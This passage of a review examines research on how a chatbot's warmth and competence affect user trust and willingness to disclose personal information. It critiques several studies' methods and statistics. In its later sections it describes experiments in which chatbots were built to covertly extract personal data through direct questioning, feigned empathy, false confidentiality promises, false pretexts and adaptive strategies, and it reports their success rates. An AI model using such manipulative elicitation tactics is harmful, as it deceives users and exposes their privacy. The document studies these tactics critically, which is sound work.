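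These results are consistent with those of Kadambi and colleagues because trusting an assistant's answers and feeling safe with it are different outcomes. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review by Li, Wu and colleagues, similarly distinguishes whether an AI system does what its users need from whether it shows good intentions towards them. The review links the first to competence and the second to warmth. An assistant can calculate the clerk's pension correctly and still pass her salary on to advertisers, so she could reasonably believe a cold assistant's figures but hesitate to tell it her salary.

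The result on risk may matter more for disclosure. Friendliness made Xiao and colleagues' shoppers feel safer, even though on a strict privacy calculus it should have had little effect. However, risk in online shopping can mean a wasted purchase as well as misused data, so this is only indirect evidence about privacy.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, measured trust with money in a trust game. Each of 400 US residents received ten tokens and could send any number of them to another player. The researchers tripled the tokens sent, and the other player could return any number. Participants first read a short description of the other player as a human or an AI agent. The description also presented the player as either a partner who wanted what was best for the participant or an opponent who wanted what was best for itself, and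 rated the player's skill as 1 or 10 out of 10.

Warmth mattered more than competence for AI players, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected the opposite. Across human and AI players, participants sent 6.31 tokens to warm players and 4.16 to cold ones. Competence made a difference of only 0.67 tokens, and again warmth and competence did not interact. Warmth also mattered more for AI than for humans. Warm players of both kinds received about 6.3 tokens, but cold humans received 4.85 and cold AI agents only 3.47.

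Competence matters little in this game because returning tokens takes no skill. The stakes were also tiny, with each token worth a penny. Still, sending tokens is more like disclosure than rating a chatbot's answers is, because the sender gives something up and then depends on the other player's goodwill. Warmth in this experiment meant a plain statement of whose interests the player served, a guarantee that real users don't get. Because it involved no friendly chat, this warmth was closer to morality than to sociability.

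### A friendly tone with the same advice

Two studies from May 2026 tested friendly tone more directly, by changing the style of an AI's advice but not its substance. In the first, *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that planned to build a new flood barrier. They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve the sum that experts wanted to set aside for the project's risks. Participants decided, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and then answered again.

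The assistant always drew on the same arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. With half the participants it was warm, praising their questions and using emojis. It tailored its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies in half of the warm conversations and half of the neutral ones. In the table, emotional trust is how comfortable participants felt about relying on the assistant, rated on a seven-point scale. The last column covers only people who had initially approved the experts' budget.

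| Assistant | Emotional trust | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 4.60 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.44 | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.56 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 4.47 | 8.2 points | 56% |

Participants noticed the friendly tone, rating the warm assistants 5.41 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.49, but they did not trust the warm assistants more. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional trust was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a large effect is unlikely.

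Yazan and colleagues also measured what they call competent trust, and warmth didn't change that either. The name is misleading, because the scale's three statements are about whether the assistant is unbiased, is honest and has integrity, qualities that belong to warmth in the SCM. Praise and emojis therefore made the assistant seem friendlier but not more honest, as one would expect if sociability and morality are separate.

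Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may already have been warm enough, since its rating was above the midpoint of the scale. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that trust stopped rising once warmth reached the medium level. Making an already polite assistant warmer may therefore add very little trust.

Without tailoring, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one. It lowered confidence in the experts by about 7.7 points less, after adjustment for differences between participants. With tailoring, it did no worse than the neutral one. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that praise looked like an attempt to persuade. The first explanation would imply a trade-off between warmth and competence, but it is untested because they did not measure perceived competence.

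Participants could not check the assistant's competence, because the city was fictional and both sides offered opinions. Even so, 57 per cent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5 per cent of the others moved towards the experts. Warmth made no detectable difference to these decisions. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment does not rule out that some would have changed their minds on a second look without one. Participants also had nothing personal to lose. Still, the result suggests that people will follow a fluent assistant whose competence they cannot test, whether or not it is warm.

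Participants who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant's honesty lower, but they were more likely to follow its argument and reject the budget.

### Whether users check

In the second study, participants could look up the answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil for plant biodiversity. A chatbot's answer was already on the screen. It was right for three of the questions and wrong for the other three. (On plants, the right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong one was Venezuela.)

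Roughly half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the others used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. The warm chatbot's answers were friendlier rewordings of the neutral ones, so they were no less accurate, unlike the answers of some models that developers train to be warm. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, click a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they opened.

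Whether people checked depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to consult other sources and preferred to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a weak way to check its answers.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but the study can't rule out that a friendly tone puts people off checking. The estimate for ordinary websites is so imprecise that the warm chatbot could have cut the odds of checking to a tenth or tripled them.

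Warmth did seem to affect what people concluded. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version, after allowing for other differences. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100 if warmth had no effect. Yazan and colleagues stress the effect for wrong answers because the p-value for right answers was just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

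The two effects were almost the same size, however, with the odds of agreement 2.1 times as high for wrong answers and 1.9 times as high for right ones. A simpler reading is that people agreed somewhat more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even for that, the evidence is modest, because the effect across all answers also missed the significance threshold (p = 0.077), and warmth did not measurably change how many questions people got right. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them cited its cheerfulness as a reason to trust it less.

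Perceived competence had a much stronger link with agreement. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. The harder they thought it was, the less they agreed with the chatbot, and this held for right answers as well as wrong ones. Their doubts thus led them to reject good answers along with bad ones. (The link may partly run the other way, since someone who has just found a website that contradicts the chatbot will naturally think the question was hard for it.)

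Checking did not reliably reveal the chatbot's actual competence either. Participants who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake the chatbot had made. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

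Checking is probably rarer in everyday use than in the study. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them and had a search button in front of them. The clerk's question is also harder to check than one about plants, because the answer depends on her circumstances. If she asks a second AI tool, she will have to tell it her salary too.

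## Experiments that asked people what they would disclose

Researchers have also asked people how willing they would be to tell a chatbot about their income, health or private lives. Three teams measured perceived warmth and competence as well, and their experiments are the closest tests of whether the SCM predicts disclosure. But stated willingness can differ a good deal from what people reveal in a conversation.

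Most of this work is dated. The experiments from before 2025 mostly used scripted chatbots or showed people a screenshot or video of someone else's conversation. People may react differently to a language model that can answer whatever they type. Even the two experiments published in 2025 used recorded speech or a fixed list of questions.

### From a chatbot's gaze to trust in a company

Pizzi and colleagues proposed that a chatbot's appearance affects how warm and competent people think it is, and that these judgements in turn affect their willingness to disclose personal information. In May 2022 they sent 451 people to a mock car-rental website, where a chatbot narrowed down the cars according to what they typed. The chatbot had either a realistic face or a cartoon version of it, which either looked straight at the user or looked away. Participants then rated the chatbot's warmth and competence,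 their scepticism towards it, their trust in the company and their willingness to disclose personal information. In December 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 800 new participants and a travel-insurance website.

The table lists the links in the chain in order. Each figure is the estimated change in a link's second item when the first rises by one point, or when the chatbot has the direct gaze or the realistic face. "Confidence" is how good users thought they were at working out other people's intentions.

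| Link | Car rental | Travel insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gaze to warmth | +0.38 | +0.30 |
| Direct gaze to competence | No reliable effect | +0.31 |
| Realistic face to warmth | No reliable effect | +0.26 |
| Realistic face to competence | +0.45 | +0.23 |
| Warmth to scepticism score | +0.61 | +0.35 |
| Competence to scepticism score, low-confidence users | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| Competence to scepticism score, high-confidence users | +0.46 | +0.56 |
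| Scepticism score to trust in the company | +0.48 | +0.80 |
| Trust to willingness to disclose | +0.68 | +0.72 |

The pictures made little difference to people's impressions. Gaze accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in warmth ratings, and the realistic face for about 1 per cent in competence ratings. There was no sign of a trade-off between warmth and competence, since a feature that raised one rating either raised the other too or had no reliable effect on it.

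The model predicts negative links from warmth to scepticism and from scepticism to trust, but both were positive. Taken literally, warmth made people more sceptical and scepticism made them more trusting, which makes little sense. The most likely explanation is that the scale was reversed, so that a high score meant little scepticism. The scale for the researchers' check on gaze seems to have been reversed too. In the car-rental study, participants gave the direct gaze a lower score for directness than the averted one (1.60 against 2.15), and the researchers counted this as a success.

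Pizzi and colleagues predicted that people who thought they were good at reading intentions would be more suspicious of a competent chatbot. They report in their results that this happened, but write in their discussion that such people were less sceptical. If the scale's scoring was reversed, the discussion is right and the prediction failed.

Their conclusion that competence mattered only in combination with users' confidence in reading intentions understates the role of competence. They based it on estimates close to zero (0.06 and 0.05), which seem to apply to an imaginary user with a confidence score of zero. In the car-rental study, the link between competence and scepticism grew by 0.07 for each point of confidence. It was already 0.34 for low-confidence users, so even their confidence score must have been about 4. Competence mattered for both groups, and only somewhat more for high-confidence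 users. The estimates for warmth may apply to the same imaginary user, so the table doesn't show whether warmth or competence mattered more.

Neither gaze nor realism had a direct effect on willingness to disclose in either study, meaning an effect that remains after allowing for the steps in between. Pizzi and colleagues therefore conclude that the chain of impressions fully explains how the picture affected disclosure. That effect was very small. Multiplying the links from direct gaze through warmth gives about 0.08 points of extra willingness in the car-rental study (0.38 × 0.61 × 0.48 × 0.68) and 0.06 in the travel-insurance study.

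The direct gaze did seem to affect shopping. On the insurance site, 52 per cent of people who saw it put a plan in their basket, compared with 42 per cent of those who saw the averted gaze. The researchers logged these purchases, the time people spent on the site and the number of messages they typed, but didn't analyse whether the messages contained anything personal.

### Phone calls to new mothers

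Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant’s Gender*, replaced scepticism and trust with the two sides of the privacy calculus, perceived risk and perceived benefit. Chinese hospitals usually telephone new mothers within a week or two of discharge to ask about their health and their care. The researchers played a recorded version of such a call, lasting about 80 seconds, to women who had given birth in the past two years. The women gave a short response after each part and then filled in a questionnaire. (The paper gives the sample as 395 women in one place and 385 in another.)

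The voice was male or female and followed one of three scripts. One script kept to the business of the call, one added some facts, and one had the assistant express feelings and opinions. Participants rated the female voice as warmer than the male one (5.78 against 5.49 out of 7) and slightly more competent (5.90 against 5.77). They also rated the emotional script as warmer than the other two, but it made no reliable difference to how competent the assistant seemed.

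Both judgements were linked to willingness to disclose. Women who rated the assistant as warm expected more benefit from disclosure, such as useful advice or concern for their health, but did not see reliably less risk. Women who rated it as competent expected more benefit and also saw less risk. Expected benefit had a much stronger link with willingness than risk did. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in expected benefit went with a rise of 0.82 standard deviations in willingness, while the same rise in perceived risk went with a fall of 0.34. When the reliable links through benefit and risk are multiplied out, warmth and competence have almost equal links with willingness, at about 0.45 each.

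The result for risk conflicts with the online-shopping experiment by Xiao and colleagues, in which only a warm style lowered perceived risk. Sun and colleagues suggest that Chinese patients judge the risk of disclosure by professional ability, but the difference in method may matter more. Xiao and colleagues gave different people warmer or more competent chatbots, whereas the links in the hospital study come from comparing women who happened to give different ratings.

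The features that Sun and colleagues varied had no detectable effect on risk, benefit or willingness. The female voice and the emotional script made the assistant seem warmer, but the women who heard them were not reliably more willing to disclose. The researchers still recommend both to encourage disclosure, reasoning that they raise warmth and that warmth is associated with willingness.

### Why mediation does not show that warmth causes disclosure

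That argument depends on mediation analysis, which Pizzi and colleagues also used. It breaks an effect into steps, for example from a direct gaze to warmth and from warmth to willingness. In these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the direct gaze or not, so a reliable difference in warmth between the groups must come from the gaze. They did not randomly assign how warm people found the chatbot, and people who found it warm may differ from the rest in ways that also affect disclosure.

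As a made-up example, suppose that half of all users like chatbots and half dislike them, and that those who like them give higher ratings for everything. Suppose also that a direct gaze raises everyone's warmth rating by 0.3 points but does not change their willingness to disclose.

| User | Gaze | Warmth | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes chatbots | Averted | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Likes chatbots | Direct | 5.3 | 5.0 |
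| Dislikes chatbots | Averted | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dislikes chatbots | Direct | 3.3 | 3.0 |

Among people who saw the same gaze, those who rated the chatbot two points warmer were also two points more willing to disclose. A researcher would therefore estimate that each point of warmth adds a point of willingness. Since the direct gaze adds 0.3 points of warmth, the researcher would conclude that it adds 0.3 points of willingness through warmth, although it changed nobody's willingness. The same analysis would give an offsetting direct effect of −0.3, but an effect of that size can easily go undetected in a real sample. The researcher would then report an indirect effect through warmth and no direct effect, which is the pattern that Pizzi and colleagues found. Their result may well have a different cause, but mediation analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

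Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, found that participants with few privacy concerns rated a chatbot as warmer and more competent, and were more willing to disclose to it. Attitudes to privacy could therefore produce a link between perceived warmth and willingness to disclose even if neither affected the other.

Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so cause and effect could also be reversed. Someone who already trusts a rental company may see its chatbot as warmer for that reason.

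A safer test is to compare willingness to disclose between the groups the researchers created. If the links in the hospital study were causal, the female voice's effects on warmth and competence should have raised willingness by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A study of that size would detect such a difference more often than not, but Sun and colleagues did not detect one. This is mild evidence against the causal reading, though the study could have missed a real difference by chance.

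### Formal and casual language

Cox and Ooi (2022), in *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?*, compared a formal and a casual chatbot style. They measured formality by parts of speech, counting nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles as formal, and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections as casual. They kept the meaning and politeness of the two versions as similar as they could. The full figures are in Cox's thesis.

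In the first experiment, 187 people in the United States looked at a screenshot of a chatbot helping someone find life insurance. The chatbot ended by asking for the customer's income, credit score or medical history. Participants imagined they were the customer and rated how likely they would be to answer and how competent the chatbot seemed, both on seven-point scales.

| Information requested | Willingness, casual | Willingness, formal | Competence, casual | Competence, formal |
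|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.03 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 5.55 |
| Credit score | 4.41 | 4.35 | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| Medical history | 3.51 | 3.48 | 4.56 | 5.40 |

People rated the formal chatbot as reliably more competent only when it asked for medical history. They also rated its tone as much more appropriate for that question (5.72 against 4.26), while warmth ratings were almost the same for both styles. In their comments, people more often called the formal version professional or polite and the casual one human-like. One person who read the casual version asking about income found it "too jovial and colloquial for such a topic".

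The extra competence did not make people more willing to share their medical history. This is unusually direct evidence about c in the earlier formula, because the formal style raised perceived competence by 0.84 points without changing warmth. But with only about 30 people in each group, Cox and Ooi could easily have missed a change of half a point.

They then had 156 people chat with a scripted chatbot about flossing. The chatbot asked what stopped them from flossing and what helped or might help them do it every day. Its formal and casual versions asked these questions in the same words and differed only in the remarks around them. This time the casual version seemed warmer (5.31 against 4.71), and the two seemed about equally competent.

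Two researchers who didn't know which chatbot each person had used then graded the answers. Among the 112 people who did not floss every day, those who talked to the formal chatbot gave more specific accounts of what stopped them and more practical ideas for what might help. In particular, they gave fewer useless answers. Across the whole sample, people wrote about 20 words with either version.

The warmer chatbot thus got worse answers, and competence can't explain the difference because it barely changed. Cox suggests that people match the effort they see in a chatbot's language, so loosely worded remarks get loosely worded replies. Few people are secretive about flossing, so the result probably has more to do with how carefully people answer than with how much they are willing to reveal.

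### Human-like wording and human-like faces

Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, found a much larger effect of style. They showed 248 users of a Chinese survey platform a video in which someone with insomnia asks a chatbot for help, and told them to imagine being that person. The chatbot's picture was either a cartoon human or a robot. Its wording was either human-like, with offers of help and encouragement at the end, or mechanical, with lines such as "Please enter a question" and "Conversation closed".

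Participants then rated how willing they were to disclose ten kinds of information, from their taste in music to their health and their longest relationship. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Picture | Human-like wording | Mechanical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon human | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot | 5.08 | 4.47 |

Human-like wording raised willingness to disclose by almost a point, while the picture made no overall difference. Chen and colleagues list earlier studies in which a human-like face increased disclosure, others in which it reduced disclosure, and one in which it made no significant difference. They also describe Sah and Peng's 2015 study of a health website, in which human-like pictures made visitors more self-conscious and less forthcoming, but human-like language made them more forthcoming.

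Chen and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to disclose when picture and wording match. They argue that a human face leads people to expect human conversation, so mechanical wording disappoints them. The averages support this only weakly. People were slightly more willing to disclose to the human picture when the wording was human-like, and to the robot when it was mechanical, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and 0.065). They were also more willing to disclose to the robot when its wording was human-like than when it was mechanical, even though mechanical wording matched its picture. A safer conclusion is that wording mattered with both pictures, and more with the human one.

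Participants also felt their personal information was safer when the wording was human-like, and this feeling of security statistically accounted for part of the gain in willingness to disclose. They had no good reason to feel safer, since neither script mentioned what would happen to their data. The experiment shows that wording affected both how secure people felt and how willing they were to disclose, but it is uncertain whether feeling secure made them more willing, for the same reason as with warmth.

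Chen and colleagues did not measure warmth or competence, so either could explain the effect. The human-like chatbot was friendlier, but it also explained its advice more fully and promised to tailor it to the user. The mechanical version was also a very poor chatbot, so the gain may have come mostly from improving on it, as the gain in trust did in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. Current assistants already write much as people do, so their designers have little to gain by removing mechanical phrases like "Conversation closed".

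### Advisers, companions and strangers

Designers can also change a chatbot's stated purpose. Liu, Xu and Yao (2023), in *Can you tell me about yourself?*, gave 299 people a screenshot of a sample conversation. They introduced the chatbot to some as a source of professional health advice and to others as a source of companionship and social support. They also varied its name, using "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot". The dialogue was otherwise the same. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to share 20 kinds of personal information, such as age, weight and mental state.

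People were more willing to disclose to the adviser (6.49) than to the companion (5.91). The difference was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in willingness. The name had no detectable effect, but people found "Sam" no more human-like than "Chatbot", so the names may have been too weak a cue.

A companion sounds warmer but less competent than an adviser. If participants saw the roles this way, competence mattered more than warmth, but Liu and colleagues did not ask them about either quality. Their explanation is closer to the privacy calculus. An adviser offers a concrete reward for disclosure, while people may doubt, at least at first, that a chatbot can meet their emotional needs. They may also feel more social pressure from a companion.

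In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) looked at whether people prefer a chatbot that will remember them. The idea comes from the way people sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again. Participants chatted with a chatbot on two days. For some it was a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation, and for others it was a "friendly companion" that would remember and get to know them. It asked about emotional matters, such as loneliness and broken relationships, in one session and about facts, such as favourite films and recent cooking, in the other.

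When the chatbot asked about emotional matters on the first day, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion. When it began with hobbies and tastes, the difference in comfort was not significant, and people enjoyed the companion more and were more eager to keep using it. In their comments, participants associated the stranger with anonymity and freedom from judgement. Some found the companion intrusive unless it had started with harmless questions.

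Friendliness can't explain these differences, because both versions presented themselves as friendly. A promise to forget is closer to morality than to sociability, and participants had no way to check it. In fact, Cox and colleagues logged the messages from both versions for debugging and word counts, but did not inspect what people had written.

Memory can also make a chatbot seem both more capable and more of a risk. Cox reports a three-week study in which 169 people talked to a chatbot once a week about flossing. Those whose chatbot referred to what they had said earlier found it more intelligent and engaging, but when it quoted their exact words, they also had more privacy concerns. This fits the suggestion from privacy calculus theory that competence can raise the perceived risk of disclosure as well as the benefit.

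### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what participants saw and what they considered disclosing, as well as in how the researchers changed the chatbot.

| Study | What participants did | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzi and colleagues | Used a chatbot on a mock shopping site | Gaze and realism of the face | Small gains in warmth and competence; no direct effect on willingness |
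| Sun and colleagues | Responded to a recorded hospital call | Voice and script | Female voice and emotional script seemed warmer; no detectable effect on willingness |
| Cox and Ooi, life insurance | Looked at a screenshot | Formal or casual style | Formal style seemed more competent for medical history; no detectable effect on willingness |
| Cox and Ooi, flossing | Chatted with a scripted chatbot | Formal or casual style | Casual style seemed warmer; formal style drew better answers |
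| Chen and colleagues | Watched a video | Wording and picture | Human-like wording raised willingness by about 1 point out of 7 |
| Liu and colleagues | Read a screenshot | Role and name | Adviser role raised willingness by about 0.6 points out of 10 |
| Cox and colleagues | Chatted on two days | Stranger or companion | Stranger was more comfortable when emotional topics came first |

Perceived warmth and competence are most clearly linked to willingness to disclose when studies compare people who rated the same kind of chatbot differently. When researchers made a chatbot seem warmer or more competent and then compared the groups, the gains in willingness were usually tiny or undetectable. Chen and colleagues did find a large effect, but they also tested the widest contrast, between ordinary conversation and something like an old computer terminal. The other teams compared versions that all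 conversed more or less normally.

The kind of information requested often affected people's willingness to disclose more than the chatbot did. In the life-insurance experiment, average willingness fell from 5.21 for income to 3.50 for medical history, while the formal style never changed it by more than about 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues averaged harmless items together with sensitive ones, so a persona that made people more willing to discuss music could raise the average without making them more willing to discuss an illness.

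People also expect different manners in different settings. Several of Cox and Ooi's participants thought a casual tone unsuitable for talking about money. Cox describes an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants in high-stakes job interviews were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a warm, cheerful one. In the hospital study, the women may have trusted the hospital enough that the voice could add little. Sun and colleagues suggest that trust in medical institutions kept perceived risk low. Someone who talks about loneliness needs less expertise from the listener and has more reason to fear judgement, which may be why a stranger with no memory was easier to talk to.

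## Experiments that counted what people disclosed

Someone who rates her willingness to discuss her income at 2 out of 5 may still give her salary when a chatbot asks for it halfway through a useful conversation. Several teams have therefore counted disclosures in transcripts rather than relying on such ratings. They usually changed warmth along with something else, such as how often the chatbot asked for personal details, so the effect of warmth is hard to separate from the effect of the other change.

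### Four ways of asking

Zhan and colleagues built twelve chatbots by combining four strategies with three freely available language models: a small one from Mistral, and a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3. All three models are now well out of date. About 125 of the 502 participants were assigned to each strategy. They could pick any topic, and they thought the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

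The benign chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information. The direct chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation. The user-benefit chatbot first helped with whatever the user wanted and then asked for personal information, on the theory that people trade privacy for usefulness. The reciprocal chatbot, the empathetic one described earlier, also helped before asking.

| Strategy | Personal facts disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | People with confirmed false details (40 in all) |
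|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest, mostly near zero | Lower | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Higher | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most | Higher | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | Lower | 4 |

Zhan and colleagues expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most personal information, but it collected no more than the direct one. The two may have behaved alike. In 54.1 per cent of cases, the direct chatbot helped users before asking for anything, although nobody had told it to.

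The best test of warmth is the comparison between the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots, because the reciprocal one was roughly the user-benefit one with sympathy added. People disclosed significantly fewer facts to the reciprocal chatbot (p < 0.001), the opposite of what we would expect if a warmer manner simply made people reveal more.

Participants liked the reciprocal chatbot better. They expressed discomfort in 33.6 per cent of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19 per cent of those with the user-benefit one, but nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal one. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one person wrote about the direct version. Participants also thought that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked for too much and had less reason to ask, yet they told these two more than they told the reciprocal one. Researchers call this gap between people's privacy concerns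 and their behaviour the privacy paradox. The term implies carelessness, but some of these participants protected themselves by lying.

Participants disclosed more personal facts to the large model than to the two small ones, and their opinions of the chatbots barely changed. Larger models usually give better answers, so this comparison is the closest the experiment came to varying competence. But a larger model may also be better at following an instruction to ask for personal information.

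### Fewer facts, but probably truer ones

Counts of disclosures include false ones. Of the 40 people whose false details the researchers confirmed, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot. These figures don't give a rate of lying, because the researchers could check only basic details, and a chatbot that drew out fewer of those would also expose fewer lies. Still, participants' own reports show a similar pattern, as people who used the reciprocal chatbot were as unlikely to admit giving false data as people who used the benign one.

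The number of true facts that an assistant collects by asking is a product of three things:

True items = requests × share answered × share truthful

Here, "requests" means the number of separate facts the assistant asks for, so a message asking for a name and an age counts as two. The figures below are invented.

| Chatbot | Requests | Share answered | Items counted | Share truthful | True items |
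|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Direct | 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.60 | 9.6 |
| Reciprocal | 15 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.95 | 11.4 |

The direct chatbot collects more items (16 against 12), but the reciprocal one collects more true items. This result depends on how much people lie. With these numbers, the direct chatbot would collect more true items if more than about 71 per cent of its items were true.

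The three factors also belong to different people. The operator decides how much the assistant asks, while the user decides whether to answer and whether to tell the truth. Warmth and competence are the user's judgements, so they can only work through the user's decisions. A raw count mixes these up with the operator's persistence, and a rude assistant that asks twenty questions can easily beat a charming one that asks five. (The formula also leaves out what people volunteer without being asked, which could be a lot in a conversation about a divorce, say.)

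Zhan and colleagues coded the conversations by hand and found that the three malicious chatbots asked for personal data about equally often, while the benign one rarely did. With the large model, people responded to 84 per cent of the user-benefit chatbot's requests and 88 per cent of the reciprocal one's, yet the reciprocal chatbot collected less. My best guess is that this was because of the questions it asked, but the transcripts are private, so I can't check.

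When one person wanted career advice, the user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age in a single message, which yields two items. The reciprocal chatbot tended to follow up on the problem the user raised, and answers to such questions may contain fewer of the facts the researchers counted.

These results don't show which chatbot collected more true facts, because Zhan and colleagues counted the people who gave false data rather than the false items they gave.

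### "Most effective" and the figure of 12.5

In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies "the most effective while minimizing perceived risks". Near the end of the paper, they write that the reciprocal chatbots drew "less but more truthful data". These statements are compatible only if "effective" means a good balance of quantity, truthfulness and lack of suspicion. That meaning is reasonable, since a fraudster has little use for a made-up date of birth and doesn't want to make the victim wary. However, in the introduction they also call these strategies the most effective "in collecting more personal data", which is inconsistent with the counts.

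However, an appendix describes the reciprocal chatbot that ran on the large model as one of the two most successful of the twelve. The disadvantage of reciprocity may therefore have shrunk or disappeared with a better model. If so, the overall ranking could be a poor guide to current assistants, which are far more capable than any of the three models.

News coverage omitted the distinction. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, in *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, that the chatbots using empathy or emotional support "extracted the most information".

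According to the King's College London press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. This is the experiment's best-known number, but the release doesn't explain the calculation, and the figure isn't in the paper's abstract or in the text of the version the researchers posted online.

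The figure is probably a ratio between one of the malicious groups and a benign group. Such ratios are unstable when the benign group discloses almost nothing. In a hypothetical example, if benign users revealed 0.8 facts on average and another group revealed 10, the ratio would be 12.5. If benign users revealed 1.6, the ratio would be about 6, with no change in the other group. In any case, the comparison is between chatbots designed to collect data and chatbots that weren't, so the figure provides very little evidence about warmth.

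### A conversation against a web form

Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new people an ordinary web form, which offered a more personalised chat in return for optional details such as age, religion and income. Only 12 people (24 per cent) filled in anything, and four of them gave false information, including all three who completed every field. By contrast, more than 90 per cent of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed something.

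The form group was not part of the original random assignment, but differences between the people are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Sympathy doesn't seem to explain it either, since with the large model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one.

A simpler explanation is that the form made refusal easy. It opened with a choice between providing data and continuing without, and most people chose to continue without. A chatbot's user isn't given that choice and has to decline one question at a time, during a conversation she started because she wanted something. The questions also follow from what she has just said. The most revealing open answer on the form was about as intimate as a liking for country music, while a chatbot participant who asked for honeymoon advice explained, after a few questions, that the couple had met at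 16 and that a parent still opposed the marriage.

Zhan and colleagues make one comparison that doesn't work, because it uses two different measures. They compare the 6 per cent of people who completed every field on the form with the 84 and 88 per cent of requests that chatbot users answered. By the standard applied to the form, someone who answered 88 per cent of a chatbot's requests would count as not having completed it.

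The form is a bit like a questionnaire about willingness, because people decide in advance and in the abstract. Their answers may well be sincere, but they don't predict well what happens once a conversation starts.

### Why this is not a clean test of warmth

The reciprocal chatbot differed from the user-benefit one in at least four ways: it sympathised, told stories, validated feelings and promised confidentiality. Any of these could have made people feel safer or lie less. The promise of confidentiality is the hardest to count as warmth, because it is a claim about the data. A cold, businesslike chatbot could make the same promise, and people might respond to it just as well.

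The stories and the supportive tone may even have worked against each other. A minority of participants found the stories artificial, while nobody complained about the tone, so a version with the tone but without the stories might have done better.

Participants thought the reciprocal chatbot's questions were about as relevant and justified as the benign chatbot's, and more so than the other two chatbots' questions. One participant said the reciprocal chatbot asked "relevant questions that helped me to expand the conversation". This sounds more like praise for competence than for warmth, because an adviser who asks good follow-up questions seems to know the job.

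Zhan and colleagues measured neither perceived warmth nor perceived competence, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that, at least for these models, adding a sympathetic manner doesn't always increase the number of facts people reveal.

### Strategies that adapt to the user

For *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built chatbots designed to obtain a particular kind of information without the user noticing. Their 84 participants were mostly young people in China with technical backgrounds. Each had nine conversations about study, work or daily life.

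Every chatbot had a hidden aim, including the baseline one, which tried to be discreet but used no special strategy. Four others each used one strategy: moving gradually from harmless topics to sensitive ones, making a wrong assumption for the user to correct, appealing to what other people do, or giving a false reason for needing the information. A sixth picked one of these four strategies at random, and a seventh picked one based on how willing and able to disclose the user seemed. In half of the experiment, the chatbots sought one specific type of information, and the table shows how often they got it.

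| Chatbot | Conversations that yielded the targeted information |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 73.3% |
| False reason | 63.3% |
| Random choice | 56.8% |
| Appeal to others | 53.5% |
| Gradual approach | 49.5% |
| Wrong assumption | 46.2% |
| Baseline | 32.7% |

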